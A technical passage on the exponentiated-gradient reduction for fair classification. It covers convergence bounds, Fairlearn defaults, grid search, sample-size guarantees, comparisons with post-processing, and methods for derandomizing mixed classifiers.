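Agarwal and colleagues prove a limit on the gap by asking how much better the penalty player could have done with hindsight. Write |K| for the number of constraints, log for the natural logarithm, and ρ for the largest amount, in either direction, by which any model's value on a constraint can differ from that constraint's limit. After T rounds, the best fixed set of multipliers would have earned the penalty player at most

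R = B·log(|K| + 1)/η + ηρ²BT

more in total than the multipliers it did use. The model player has no such regret, since it sees each round's multipliers before it replies. For any fixed λ we then have

L(Q̂, λ) ≤ average of L(hₜ, λₜ) + R/T ≤ L(Q̂, λ̂) + R/T.

The first step is the hindsight limit. The second holds because hₜ was the best reply to λₜ, so Q̂ could not have cost less against the same multipliers. The penalty player can therefore gain at most R/T by leaving the averages, and a similar argument gives the same limit for the model player:

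gap after T rounds ≤ B·log(|K| + 1)/(ηT) + ηρ²B.

The first term shrinks as the rounds go on, and the second doesn't. A large η makes the multipliers react quickly but leaves them swinging around the solution. In the two-model example ρ is 0.25, and with η = 1 the second term is 0.125, so the theorem can't promise a gap below that however long we wait. (The actual gap does get smaller.) Setting η = ν/(2ρ²B) makes the second term equal to half of ν, and the loop then stops after at most

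4ρ²B²·log(|K| + 1)/ν²

rounds. For the example with ν = 0.01, this means η = 0.04 and about 16,000 rounds.

Under demographic parity there are two constraints per group. A group's rate differs from the overall rate by at most 1, and the slack is at most 1, so ρ is at most 2. The bound becomes

16B²·log(2|A| + 1)/ν²,

where |A| is the number of groups. With B = 10, ν = 0.01 and two groups, it is about 26 million rounds. The gap check makes that up to 52 million trainings, and at one second each they would take about 20 months. The figure for equalized odds, where the logarithm is log(4|A| + 1), is 35 million rounds.

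Part of this is loose arithmetic. With a slack of 0.05, ρ is at most 1.05 instead of 2, which cuts the 26 million to about 7 million. The squares matter more. Halving the tolerance quadruples the bound, and so does doubling the cap. More data raises it too. To keep the optimization error in line with the sampling error, Agarwal and colleagues let B grow and ν shrink with the size of the data set. For most kinds of model the bound then grows with the square of the number of examples, so ten times the data means a hundred times as many rounds. (The next section deals with error on new data.)

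### What Fairlearn runs

Agarwal and colleagues released their code as Fairlearn, an open-source Python library that began at Microsoft. Its loop stops after 50 rounds by default, whatever the bound is. A version of Fairlearn's *exponentiated_gradient.py* from before release 0.5.0 shows how the library can use so few rounds. The current documentation lists the same default values.

| Quantity | Default in Fairlearn |
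|---|---|
| Cap B | 1/eps, with eps = 0.01, so 100 |
| Learning rate η | 2/B at the start, so 0.02 |
| Tolerance ν | Set from the first model's errors |
| Maximum number of rounds | 50 |
| Linear programme after each round | On |

With B = 100, ν = 0.01 and two groups, the algorithm could need up to 2.6 billion rounds under the theorem and, with ρ = 2, would use a learning rate of 0.0000125. Fairlearn starts with a rate of 2/B, or 0.02, which is 1,600 times as large. Dividing by B serves to keep the product of η and B at 2 whatever cap the user picks, and the first changes in the multipliers depend mainly on this product. The product is also 2 in the worked example, where Fairlearn's values would change the net multiplier in round 2 from 0.157 to 0.160.

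In later rounds, each score would fall by only 0.001 when model 2 is chosen, so model 1 would not be chosen again for almost 1,400 rounds. If the library took a plain average of the first 50 rounds, it would return a mixture that gives model 1 a weight of 4% instead of 25%.

Fairlearn avoids this by also solving the saddle-point problem exactly for the models found so far, from the second round on. The full linear programme is too large for any solver, but it is easy to solve when restricted to a few dozen models. In the example, the base learner has produced both models by round 3, and the linear programme immediately returns the 25/75 mixture. The slow game is then needed only to find useful models, because the linear programme calculates their proportions.

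After each round, the code compares the gap of the plain average with the gap of the linear programme's mixture, and keeps whichever mixture has the smaller gap. It stops once the gap is below ν and a minimum number of rounds has passed. If the gap has not improved enough between two checks, the code lowers η. It returns the best mixture from any round, which may not be the one from the last round.

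The automatic tolerance is proportional to the standard deviation of the first model's errors divided by √n. For a first model with a 10% error rate and 10,000 examples, that quotient is 0.3/100 = 0.003. An error rate estimated from that many examples is only precise to about 0.003, so a much smaller gap would be of little use.

Dropping the theorem's learning rate gives up the guarantee that the gap will eventually become small, but the limits on error and violation still hold for any mixture with a small gap, however the program found it. A user can therefore judge the result by the final gap, which can be read from the fitted object. This check can mislead if the base learner misses the best reply in step 4, because the model player's possible gain then looks smaller than it is, and the gap may too. The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* lists slow convergence,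 sensitivity to the learning rate and tolerance, and the heavy computation needed for repeated training among the technique's limitations.

In round 1 of the example, the multipliers of 0.4 on "not above" and 0.4 on "not below" have no effect on the choice of model, but each is multiplied by the slack and subtracted from L. The penalty player would do better to set both to zero. Fairlearn also has a function, `project_lambda`, that makes such replacements, and the new multipliers give the same L or a higher one for every possible model.

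The parameter eps is easy to misread because its meaning changed in release 0.5.0. Before then, eps was the slack and also set the cap, B = 1/eps. The violation could exceed the slack by up to (1 + 2ν)/B, or about eps, so the total violation was at most about twice eps. Since 0.5.0, eps has set only the cap, and the user specifies the slack separately in the constraint. Raising eps from 0.01 to 0.1 now lowers B from 100 to 10 without changing the slack. The result may still be less fair, because the bound on the excess rises from about 0.01 to about 0.1.

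The slack can also be a ratio r. Fairlearn's user guide, *Mitigation*, requires each group's rate to be at least r times the overall rate, and the overall rate to be at least r times each group's. Both conditions are linear, so they fit the reduction. But r = 0.8 does not reproduce the four-fifths rule, which compares groups with each other. Two groups of equal size with rates of 32% and 48% pass at r = 0.8, though the lower rate is only 67% of the higher. For two groups of equal size, r has to be at least about 0.89 to guarantee that the four-fifths rule is met.

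The library's reductions do not yet support outcomes with more than two classes. Boubekraoui (2026) extends the method to such outcomes in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness in Binary and Multi-class*.

### Grid search

Agarwal and colleagues offer a second reduction for users who need a single model, even if it is less accurate than the mixture or breaks the rule slightly. At the saddle point, every model in the mixture is a best reply to the final multipliers, so anyone who knew those multipliers could get such a model with one call to the base learner. When there are few constraints, we can train one model for each point on a grid of multipliers and pick the one with the best combination of accuracy and fairness. These models can be trained in parallel, whereas the exponentiated-gradient loop has to wait for each model before it can set the next costs.

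Demographic parity with two groups has four multipliers, but the grid needs only one dimension. The four reduce to two net multipliers, which affect training only through δ₁ and δ₂, the amounts they add to the loss for an approval in each group. These amounts average to zero across the population, so p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ = 0, and choosing δ₁ determines δ₂ = −p₁δ₁/p₂.

With four groups there are four adjustments and still one equation, so three adjustments are free. Equalized odds has a separate set of adjustments, with its own equation, for each of the two true outcomes, so four groups leave three free per outcome, or six in total. The last column is based on ten values in each dimension.

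| Number of groups | Dimensions, demographic parity | Dimensions, equalized odds | Models to train (parity / odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 / 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 100 / 10,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 1,000 / 1,000,000 |

Agarwal and colleagues ran into this problem with a data set on adult incomes, where combining sex with race (white or non-white) gave four groups. They judged that a grid search would take too much computation there and ran only the exponentiated-gradient loop, whose bound grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints. On the data sets with two groups, the grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data.

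In the two-model example, grid search returns model 1 whenever δ₁ is below 0.4 and model 2 whenever it is above. A finer grid would not help, because no single model matches the mixture's error of 0.16 at a disparity of 0.05. The user has to choose between an error of 0.10 with a disparity of 0.20 and an error of 0.18 with no disparity.

Fairlearn's grid search trains 10 models by default. It has accepted more than two groups since release 0.4.6, but four groups need a three-dimensional grid, and 10 models in total allow only about two values per dimension. A user with four groups should therefore train more than 10.

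Fairlearn's *grid_search.py* then picks the model with the lowest weighted sum of its error and its largest violation, which are weighted equally by default. Model 1 scores 0.5·0.10 + 0.5·0.20 = 0.15 and model 2 scores 0.09, so the library would return model 2. If the user put less than about 29% of the weight on the violation, it would return model 1. The choice does not depend on the slack, so a user who needs the disparity to stay under a fixed limit should check the trained models against that limit.

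## Guarantees and test results in classification

The gap check in the exponentiated-gradient loop shows how good a mixture is on the training data. A lender needs the mixture to be accurate and fair for people who have not applied yet, and Agarwal and colleagues proved a second theorem about them. Write Q̂ for the mixture that the loop returns, and Q* for the most accurate mixture that satisfies the fairness rule in the whole population. With high probability,

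err(Q̂) ≤ err(Q*) + 2ν + Õ(n^(−α)),

and Q̂ misses constraint k by at most

(1 + 2ν)/B + Σⱼ |Mₖⱼ| · Õ(nⱼ^(−α)).

Here n is the number of training examples, and nⱼ is the number that go into the average μⱼ, such as the number of applicants in group 1. Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. The terms 2ν and (1 + 2ν)/B are the limits that already held on the training data. The other terms account for sampling error. The one for accuracy shrinks as the data set grows, and each one for fairness shrinks as its group grows.

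The exponent α depends on the kind of model. It is 1/2 for most kinds, including neural networks and linear models with bounded weights, so quadrupling the data halves the term. More rounds of training can reduce ν and allow a higher B, but they do not change the terms with n and nⱼ.

### A group of 200 and a group of 20,000

The appendix to the 2018 paper gives the constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training value of μⱼ differs from its population value, for every model in the family at once, by at most

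2R(nⱼ) + 2/√nⱼ + √(ln(2/δ)/(2nⱼ)).

R(m) is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely its best model can match m coin flips. A family that matches coin flips well can also fit chance patterns in the training sample.

Suppose a lender has 20,000 applicants in group 1 and 200 in group 2, and imposes demographic parity. The theorem then covers three selection rates and the error, so setting δ = 0.0125 makes all four limits hold together with 95% probability. The table uses B = 100 and ν = 0.01. It leaves out R, which would raise every figure except the part of the last row that comes from the cap.

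| | Group of 20,000 | Group of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error in the group's selection rate | 0.025 | 0.254 |
| Sampling error in the overall selection rate | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Slack that the theorem requires | 0.051 | 0.279 |
| Limit on the group's true distance from the overall rate | 0.11 | 0.57 |

If the overall selection rate is 40%, the guarantee allows the smaller group any selection rate from 0% to 97%. The guarantee is weaker for equalized odds, which splits each group by outcome. If only 20 of the smaller group's 200 people repaid, the bound on the difference in true positive rates is above 1, which rules nothing out because two rates can never differ by more than 1.

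The last row counts the sampling error twice, because the slack must be wide enough for Q* to pass on the training sample and the mixture's violation in the sample may understate its true violation. Setting the slack to 0.01 for both groups would lower the small group's limit from 0.57 to about 0.30, but Q* might then fail the test on the training data, so the accuracy guarantee would no longer hold.

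These limits are wide because they have to hold for every model the loop might pick after seeing the data. Once the mixture is finished, the lender can test it on people left out of training. If the selection rate is near 50%, a test on 200 people estimates it to within about 7 percentage points, and a test on 20,000 people to within about 0.7. A user with a small group therefore learns more from such a test than from the theorem, but the margin for the smaller group is still ten times as wide as for the larger one.

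### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the base learner finds the lowest-cost model in every round, which most real learners don't do. Logistic regression, for example, minimizes a smooth substitute for the weighted count of mistakes. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, allow the learner to miss the lowest cost by up to τ in each round, and τ then adds to the limit on the gap. This is reassuring if τ is small, but users usually can't measure it.

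The theorem also requires new applicants to come from the same population as the training data. It no longer applies if a lender starts advertising to a different public or a recession changes who repays. Q* is only the best fair mixture of the models that the base learner can produce, so if those models are all poor, the theorem only guarantees a result close to a poor mixture.

### The 2018 experiments

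Agarwal and colleagues tested the reduction on four data sets, all of them already common in fairness research or soon to be.

| Data set | Examples | What the model predicts | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 a year | Sex |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Race (black or white) |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Race (black or white) |
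| Dutch census | 60,420 | Having a prestigious occupation | Sex |

They also ran the Adult dataset with four groups defined by sex and race. In each case they trained on a random 75% of the examples and tested on the rest, with logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees as base learners. They varied the slack from 0.001 to 0.1 to trace the trade-off between error and disparity.

The tests compared the reduction with three other methods. Two were preprocessing methods from Kamiran and Calders, reweighting and relabelling. Relabelling trains a model, flips the labels of examples near its decision boundary until the disparity is gone, and trains again. The third was Hardt, Price and Srebro's post-processing method, which adjusts the output of a trained model.

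Almost every method removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, so no method could do much better than the rest. The Dutch census data was the exception, with the largest relative rise in error. Relabelling often produced models that another method beat on both error and disparity. Reweighting did not, but it often left a lot of disparity. Post-processing reduced disparity to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its error was sometimes higher than the reduction's at a similarly low disparity and sometimes about the same.

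Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the reduction beat or matched the other methods "up to statistical uncertainty". It was bound to do so on the training data, because it solves directly for the best trade-off there. The real evidence therefore comes from the test data, where many of the comparisons were ties. Grid search, where feasible, did almost as well on the test data as the full loop.

### How post-processing equalizes error rates

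A tie between the reduction and post-processing matters because post-processing takes much less computation. It uses the scores an existing model gives each person, without retraining the model.

Each cut-off on the score gives a group a false positive rate and a true positive rate. Plotting these pairs for all cut-offs gives the group's ROC curve. Choosing between two cut-offs at random gives any point on the straight line between them, so a lender can reach every point in the area that the curve encloses. Equalized odds requires the same point for every group, so the method picks the point with the lowest error in the region where the groups' areas overlap.

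Suppose the score works better for group 1. At a false positive rate of 10%, the lender can approve 80% of the repayers in group 1 but only 60% of those in group 2. If the best common point is 10% and 60%, the lender has to make worse decisions in group 1. It could approve a random 2.9% of that group, reject a random 25.7% and apply the normal cut-off to the remaining 71.4%. The false positive rate is then 0.714·10% + 2.9% = 10%, and the true positive rate is 0.714·80% + 2.9% = 60%.

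Exact equality thus reduces accuracy for every group except the one with the worst score. Allowing a little slack helps a lot, because each group can then stay closer to its own best point. In 2018 the standard software for post-processing offered only exact equality, while the reduction allowed some slack. This difference may explain some of the reduction's advantage.

### Is the retraining worth it?

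Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, set out to remove this difference and one other. Earlier comparisons had also used different underlying models, so a fairness method could win just because its base learner was better. (Moritz Hardt is also an author of the 2016 paper on post-processing, just as the 2018 tests came from the reduction's own authors.)

To allow some difference in error rates between groups, they wrote post-processing as a linear programme that limits the gap between any two groups to a chosen r. To compare the models on equal terms, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes a model trained under a fairness rule and chooses the cut-off for each group that makes it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's underlying scores are.

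They used five large data sets from the American Community Survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each and four racial groups, and a smaller survey of medical care with 49,075 people. There were 20 methods in all. Four were ordinary learners: boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The others paired these learners with a fairness method, and the exponentiated-gradient reduction appeared with all four. For each data set the procedure was:

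1. Train each method 50 times with random settings, which gives 1,000 models.
2. Unprocess all of them on validation data, and select the single most accurate one.
3. Post-process that one model to every level of violation, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

Including repeats on two racial groups only, the experiments covered 11,000 models. The single post-processed model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness violation, within 95% confidence intervals, on every data set. Among the methods that intervene before or during training, the two best were the reduction and FairGBM, a version of boosted trees with built-in fairness constraints.

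The reduction took about ten times as long to fit as plain boosted trees, and on some data sets the two reductions took up to a hundred times as long. Post-processing added little to the base model's training time. Cruz and Hardt also had to reserve 64 gigabytes of memory for each run of a reduction, compared with a minimum of 16 for other methods.

They had a theoretical reason to expect this result. Hardt, Price and Srebro had proved that if a score is close to the true probability of the outcome given everything known about the person, post-processing it is close to optimal. Boosted trees on a million rows of census data probably produce such scores. On the much smaller medical survey, the confidence intervals were wide, so the test was weak.

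On three of the five census data sets, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. For the data set on changes of address, that method was the grid-search reduction. This complicates the advice to take the most accurate model and adjust it, because someone who trained only ordinary models would have missed them. Cruz and Hardt suggest that fairness methods may find better scores partly because they use much more computing.

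The test was also easier with fewer groups. On the income data, the most accurate model had a violation of 0.38 with four racial groups and 0.16 with two. On two of the other data sets, the violation with two groups was below 0.01 without any correction for fairness, so results on two groups can make any method look good.

### What remains of the case for the reduction

In 2018 Agarwal and colleagues listed several advantages of the reduction over post-processing. One was that users could choose any trade-off between accuracy and fairness, which Cruz and Hardt's linear programme now also allows. Another was that the reduction handled more fairness rules, but Cruz and Hardt point out that post-processing can in principle work with any rule on the joint distribution of outcomes, predictions and groups. They tested only equalized odds, so their results don't show how the two methods compare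 under demographic parity.

The reduction's strongest remaining advantage over post-processing is that its finished mixture can be applied without a new applicant's protected attribute, which group-specific cut-offs require. For an insurer that may not price by sex, the fact that post-processing takes less computation hardly matters.

In the 2018 experiments, Agarwal and colleagues gave every method the protected attribute as a feature in both training and testing, to make the comparison with post-processing fair. The results therefore provide little evidence of how much accuracy the reduction loses without the attribute, which is when a user has most reason to choose it.

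The other defence concerns restricted model classes. A lender may have to use a short scorecard that staff can explain, and its scores may be far from the true probabilities. Post-processing can then start from the wrong model. In an invented example, the scorecard can use only one of two yes/no features, group 1 has 80% of the applicants, and half of each group repay.

| Feature | Error in group 1 | Error in group 2 | Overall error | Error under exact equalized odds |
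|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2% | 50% | 11.6% | 50% |
| Feature 2 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Ordinary training picks feature 1, which has the lower overall error. But feature 1 carries no information about repayment in group 2, so post-processing can equalize the error rates only by making the decisions in group 1 equally useless. The reduction raises the penalty on feature 1 until the learner switches to feature 2. (The table assumes that each feature makes false positives and false negatives at the same rate.)

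Woodworth and colleagues published counterexamples to the optimality of post-processing in 2017. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge them but reply that they found no such case among their 11,000 models. This is convincing for large tables and flexible learners, which would use both features in the invented case. It is less convincing for someone who has to use a simple model, because although Cruz and Hardt's study included logistic regression, the single model they post-processed was always a boosted-tree model. They also did not test images or text.

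### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks that include the reduction are smaller. Defrance and colleagues complain that researchers often compare new fairness methods with the same few methods from 2016 to 2019. They argue that no general leaderboard is possible, because what counts as bias depends so much on the setting.

Boubekraoui and colleagues retested the original reduction on three data sets with yes/no outcomes: a version of Adult (30,940 people), a version of COMPAS (6,167) and German Credit (1,000). They used logistic regression and ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. In the table, the parity gap is the difference in selection rates between two groups. The equal-opportunity gap is the difference between the groups in the share of people with a given true outcome whom the model classifies correctly. The "both rules" rows show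 results for their own extension, which enforces demographic parity and equalized odds together.

| Data set | Training | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 0.185 | 0.140 | 83.6% |
| | Demographic parity | 0.018 | 0.269 | 81.7% |
| | Equalized odds | 0.095 | 0.042 | 82.2% |
| | Both rules | 0.077 | 0.119 | 82.9% |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 0.174 | 0.102 | 67.5% |
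| | Demographic parity | 0.041 | 0.061 | 66.5% |
| | Equalized odds | 0.047 | 0.032 | 66.7% |
| | Both rules | 0.063 | 0.038 | 67.0% |
| German Credit | Ordinary | 0.212 | 0.181 | 75.2% |
| | Demographic parity | 0.109 | 0.106 | 74.2% |
| | Equalized odds | 0.155 | 0.139 | 74.8% |
| | Both rules | 0.155 | 0.116 | 74.6% |

On Adult, imposing parity through the reduction cut the parity gap by 90% and lowered accuracy by about two points, but it nearly doubled the equal-opportunity gap. The two rules conflict here as they did in the lending example. On COMPAS, both gaps shrank whichever rule the researchers imposed.

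The German Credit results show the problem of small groups. Each test set had only 100 people, and the standard deviation of the parity gap across test sets was 0.065 to 0.126, as large as many of the gaps. Even with demographic parity imposed in training, the average gap on new data was 0.109.

The same conflict between rules arose in a practical trial. In May 2024, researchers spent a week working on fairness in models like those of the payments company Mastercard, using synthetic records of a million card customers. Each model predicted whether a customer would soon spend money in a particular industry for the first time. The Alan Turing Institute's *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes how they applied the reduction to boosted trees, with demographic parity as the constraint. They then checked several error rates for each group and counted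 a failure when a rate differed by more than 20% from a reference group's.

In the one industry example, the number of failures fell from five to four. Precision improved, but a new failure appeared in the true positive rate by age. That isn't surprising, since demographic parity doesn't constrain true positive rates. The example covers one label in a short exercise, so it is better evidence about choosing the right rule than about the method's quality.

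### More than two classes, and more than one rule

Boubekraoui and colleagues mainly aimed to extend the reduction to outcomes with several classes, such as low, medium and high admission scores. They require each class to be assigned at the same rate in every group, so nobody has to choose a favorable class. For two groups and K classes, this gives 4K constraints for demographic parity and 4K² for equalized odds. With five classes, imposing both requires 120 constraints.

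The game between models and penalties stays the same, but the training step is harder. With two classes, a pair of costs is equivalent to one label and one weight. Three classes might have costs of 0, 0.1 and 1, which the extension also converts to one label and one weight, so it treats the second and third classes as equally bad. Even a perfect learner then solves only an approximation of the real problem.

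They tested the extension on seven multi-class data sets and the three data sets in the table above, against six baselines, including ordinary learners, a preprocessing method called DEMV and a post-processing method called Blackbox. On the multi-class data with logistic regression, at least one version of the extension beat the ordinary model on both fairness and F1 score (an average of precision and recall) in 90.5% of comparisons. Blackbox did worse than plain logistic regression. DEMV came closer to the extension, and with random forests it was the best method. Training with the extension took 6 to 10 seconds on a laptop, compared with 2 seconds for logistic regression alone.

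Some of these wins were easy. One data set grades the quality of wines and treats the type of wine as the protected attribute. The ordinary model's accuracy was 45.4%, barely better than the 45.3% it would get by giving every wine the most common grade. A model that did so would satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds perfectly, so a nearly constant model can be made fairer with almost no loss of accuracy. On a data set about crime in 1,994 US communities, where the ordinary model was more useful, enforcing demographic parity cut accuracy from 47.4% to 34.3%.

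The benefit of combining two rules is also unclear. Agarwal and colleagues' matrix form already allowed such combinations, and in the table above the original reduction with equalized odds alone narrowed both gaps on all three data sets. On Adult, it left a much smaller equal-opportunity gap than the combined version (0.042 against 0.119) but a slightly larger parity gap. The comparison also does not address Cruz and Hardt's argument, because Blackbox was the only post-processing method included and nobody adjusted the most accurate available model to a chosen slack.

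### Overlapping subgroups and imbalanced data

A model can be fair to men and women, and to white and non-white people, but unfair to combinations of sex and race. Suppose the four combinations are equally common and a lender approves all white women, all non-white men and nobody else. Both sexes and both racial groups then have a selection rate of 50%. Each combination can be treated as a separate group, as in the four-group version of Adult, but ten yes/no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, and 20,000 applicants would leave about 20 people in each. Having so few people per group is a more serious problem than having so many constraints. Agarwal and colleagues say their workshop paper led Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu to extend the approach to combinations of attributes in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018).

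Small groups cause particular trouble for large neural networks, which can fit the training data almost perfectly. A network that makes no mistakes on the training data satisfies equalized odds there, even if it violates equalized odds on new data. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with sex as the protected attribute. From training to test data, the violation of equalized odds rose more than ten times as much as the classification error.

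Their remedy changes the base learner's loss. During training they subtract a margin from the score of the correct class, so the network has to score that class higher than the others by at least the margin. The margin is larger for classes with few examples, and the user can enlarge it for the smaller group within a class. The trained model does not need group membership to make predictions. The table gives violations of equalized odds with a slack of 0.01.

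| Data, model and reduction | Loss | Violation in training | Violation in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs, neural network, grid search | Ordinary | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| | FIFA | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Adult, logistic regression, exponentiated gradient | Ordinary | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| | FIFA | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Dutch census, logistic regression, exponentiated gradient | Ordinary | 3.8% | 4.4% |
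| | FIFA | 3.7% | 4.4% |

The effect on the photographs is large, and it held up when Deng and colleagues repeated the training 20 times. The result on Adult is harder to interpret because, with the ordinary loss, the violation was the same in training and testing, leaving no gap for the method to close. Deng and colleagues also chose the settings that did best on the test data, which probably biases the comparison in favor of FIFA because it has more settings to choose from.

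They used grid search for the photographs because the exponentiated-gradient loop has to store all its intermediate models to make a prediction, which takes too much memory with large neural networks.

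## Random predictions and how to replace them with one model

The exponentiated-gradient loop returns a list of models with a probability for each. To score an applicant, Fairlearn draws one of these models at random, and it draws again for every person and every request. Two identical applicants can therefore get different predictions, and so can one applicant who is scored twice.

In the earlier two-model example, the best mixture used model 1 with probability 25% and model 2 with probability 75%. Model 1 selected 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, and model 2 selected 40% of each. Suppose the two models disagree about as few people as these rates allow. They then agree about 80% of each group, so those decisions are not random. Only model 1 selects the other 20% of group 1, who therefore have a 25% chance of selection, and only model 2 selects the other 20% of group 2, who have a 75% chance.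 Two identical applicants from either of these 20% subgroups get different decisions with probability 2 · 0.25 · 0.75 = 37.5%.

### Objections and replies

In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019) report that some practitioners object to random predictions on ethical grounds. Others find such models hard to debug and test. The Alan Turing Institute warns against them where decisions must be consistent. Decisions are also awkward to explain, because a rejected applicant may learn that another model in the same system would have approved the same application.

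People can also exploit the randomness by asking again. Cotter and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that catches a message 99% of the time. A spammer who sends 300 copies, each with its own draw, has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. In the lending example, someone with a 25% chance of approval who applies ten times has a 94% chance of at least one approval. If everyone kept reapplying, the lender would eventually approve everyone whom either model approves, which is 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. This would also undo the fairness rule, because the gap between the groups would grow from 10 points to 20.

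The lender can prevent this by storing each person's draw and reusing it. This doesn't change the expected selection rates, because each person still has a separate draw. Fairlearn's `random_state` setting fixes a sequence of random numbers, not the number for a particular person, so an applicant who is third in one batch and tenth in the next can still get different answers. If the lender scores applicants one at a time with the same setting, they all get the same random number.

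Storing the draw doesn't resolve the complaint that identical people are treated differently. Cotter and colleagues reply that people often accept a lottery as fair, whatever their own result, if they think the mechanism is fair. This argument seems more persuasive for scarce goods, such as school places, than for insurance prices, where there is nothing to ration.

Another reply is that the mixture often contains few models. In the experiments by Cotter and colleagues, which used a different solver, the mixtures had three to eight. Someone could inspect each model in a mixture that small, but having few models doesn't make the decisions less random. For example, if a mixture has two equally likely models that disagree about everyone, each person's decision has a 50% chance of going either way.

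### Turning a mixture into one model

The simplest solution is to keep one of the trained models, as grid search does. In the example, only model 2 satisfies the rule, and its error is 2 points higher than the mixture's. When Cotter and colleagues imposed 24 constraints at once, the best single model from their solver violated them much more than the mixture did.

The alternative, called derandomization, is to keep the whole mixture but remove the randomness from its predictions. Let f(x) be the total probability of the models that approve a person with features x. In the example, f(x) can be 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1. The table compares a random draw with three deterministic ways to use f.

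| Method | Selection rates, group 1 / group 2 | Identical applicants | Similar applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| New draw for each request | 45% / 35% on average | May get different answers | May get different answers |
| Majority vote | 40% / 40% | Same answer | Usually the same answer |
| Hashed features | Near 45% / 35% in large groups | Same answer | May get different answers |
| One random threshold | 60% / 40%, 40% / 40% or 40% / 20% | Same answer | Usually the same answer |

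A majority vote approves everyone with f(x) above 1/2. In the example, this reproduces model 2. The vote works well if f is close to 0 or 1 for most people, but if f were 0.51 for everyone, it would approve everyone, while the mixture would reject 49%. Cotter and colleagues ran tests on six data sets that aimed to match true positive rates between a protected group and the whole population, and found that majority voting did poorly on three. On the law school data, it changed the fairness measure by 0.11 on test data, compared with 0.03 for hashing.

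A hash function is a fixed rule that turns any input into a random-looking number. The lender hashes the applicant's features into a number between 0 and 1, and approves the applicant if f(x) is at least that number. Applicants with the same features always get the same decision, but approvals look random across different applicants. In the example, the hash would typically move a group's selection rate by about 1.4 percentage points if the group has 200 people, and by about 0.14 points if it has 20,000.

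This works only if people's features differ. Cotter and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule can closely match a mixture if many people share exactly the same features and f is far from 0 and 1 for them. Suppose 30% of a group have identical features and f = 0.25. A deterministic rule must approve all of them or none, and approving none lowers the group's selection rate by 7.5 percentage points. A short scorecard with few possible answers could easily produce this situation. The lender could hash an application number instead, but people with identical features would then get different decisions again.

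People can also game hashing by slightly changing their inputs. A spammer who adds a space to a message gets a new hash, and so does a driver who changes the declared mileage by one kilometre. Honest applicants with an unlucky hash are rejected every time. Cotter and colleagues credit Nathan Srebro, a co-author of the post-processing method for equalized odds, with pointing out that replacing a random choice with an arbitrary one is not necessarily an improvement.

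Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, measured how much hashing harms the principle that similar people should get similar answers. They require the predictions for two people x and x′ to satisfy

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ α·d(x, x′) + β,

where d is a chosen measure of how different the two people are. For a deterministic rule, the left side becomes the probability, over the choice of hash or threshold, that the two get different answers. The term β is an allowance that applies even to people who are almost identical. A separate coin toss for each person needs β = 1/2. Wu and colleagues prove that hashing can need almost as much, even when the original mixture gave similar people nearly equal chances. Their proof uses a worst case in which f is close to 1/2 for everyone, so hashing does less harm when the models mostly agree.

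A single random threshold avoids this problem. The lender draws a random number r once and approves everyone with f(x) ≥ r. Two people with f values of 0.48 and 0.52 get different answers only if r falls between those values, which has a 4% chance. Wu and colleagues show that no other method preserves this kind of fairness better.

The drawback is that group selection rates are right only on average over the possible thresholds. In the example, r is at most 0.25 with probability 1/4, and the rates are then 60% and 40%. It is between 0.25 and 0.75 with probability 1/2, and both rates are then 40%. It is above 0.75, also with probability 1/4, and the rates are then 40% and 20%. So there is a 50% chance of a 20-point gap, although the slack allows only 10 points, and having more applicants does not reduce this chance.

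Two compromises are meant to treat similar people alike while still controlling the group rates. Wu and colleagues use locality-sensitive hashing, which usually gives similar people the same number. Their method raises α by at most 1/2 and β by only a small amount. Cotter and colleagues propose variable binning, which sorts people into bins by their position along one direction in the space of features, then divides each bin into one stretch per model, in proportion to the models' probabilities. With fewer bins, more neighbours share a model, but the group rates become less accurate. Both methods require the user to decide which applicants count as similar, which is itself a judgment about fairness.

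### Averaging the models in regression

Regression predictions can be random in the same way. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) extends the reduction to regression, and its predictor also draws a model at random and uses that model's prediction. Fairlearn does the same instead of averaging the models' predictions. An insurer that used Fairlearn's predictions directly could quote €400 to one customer and €600 to an identical one.

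Averaging is tempting here because, unlike the average of a 0 and a 1 in a yes/no decision, the average of two prices is still a price. It gives one fixed prediction for each person:

f̄(x) = Σ_f Q(f)·f(x).

Fairlearn stores the models and their probabilities, so a user can calculate the average f̄ directly. If all the models are linear, f̄ is also linear, with averaged coefficients. Whether averaging preserves fairness depends on the fairness rule.

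Averaging the models preserves mean parity exactly. A group's average prediction under f̄ is Σ_f Q(f)·E[f(X) | A = a], which is also its expected average when models are drawn at random from Q. If the random predictions satisfy parity within some slack, f̄ therefore satisfies it within the same slack.

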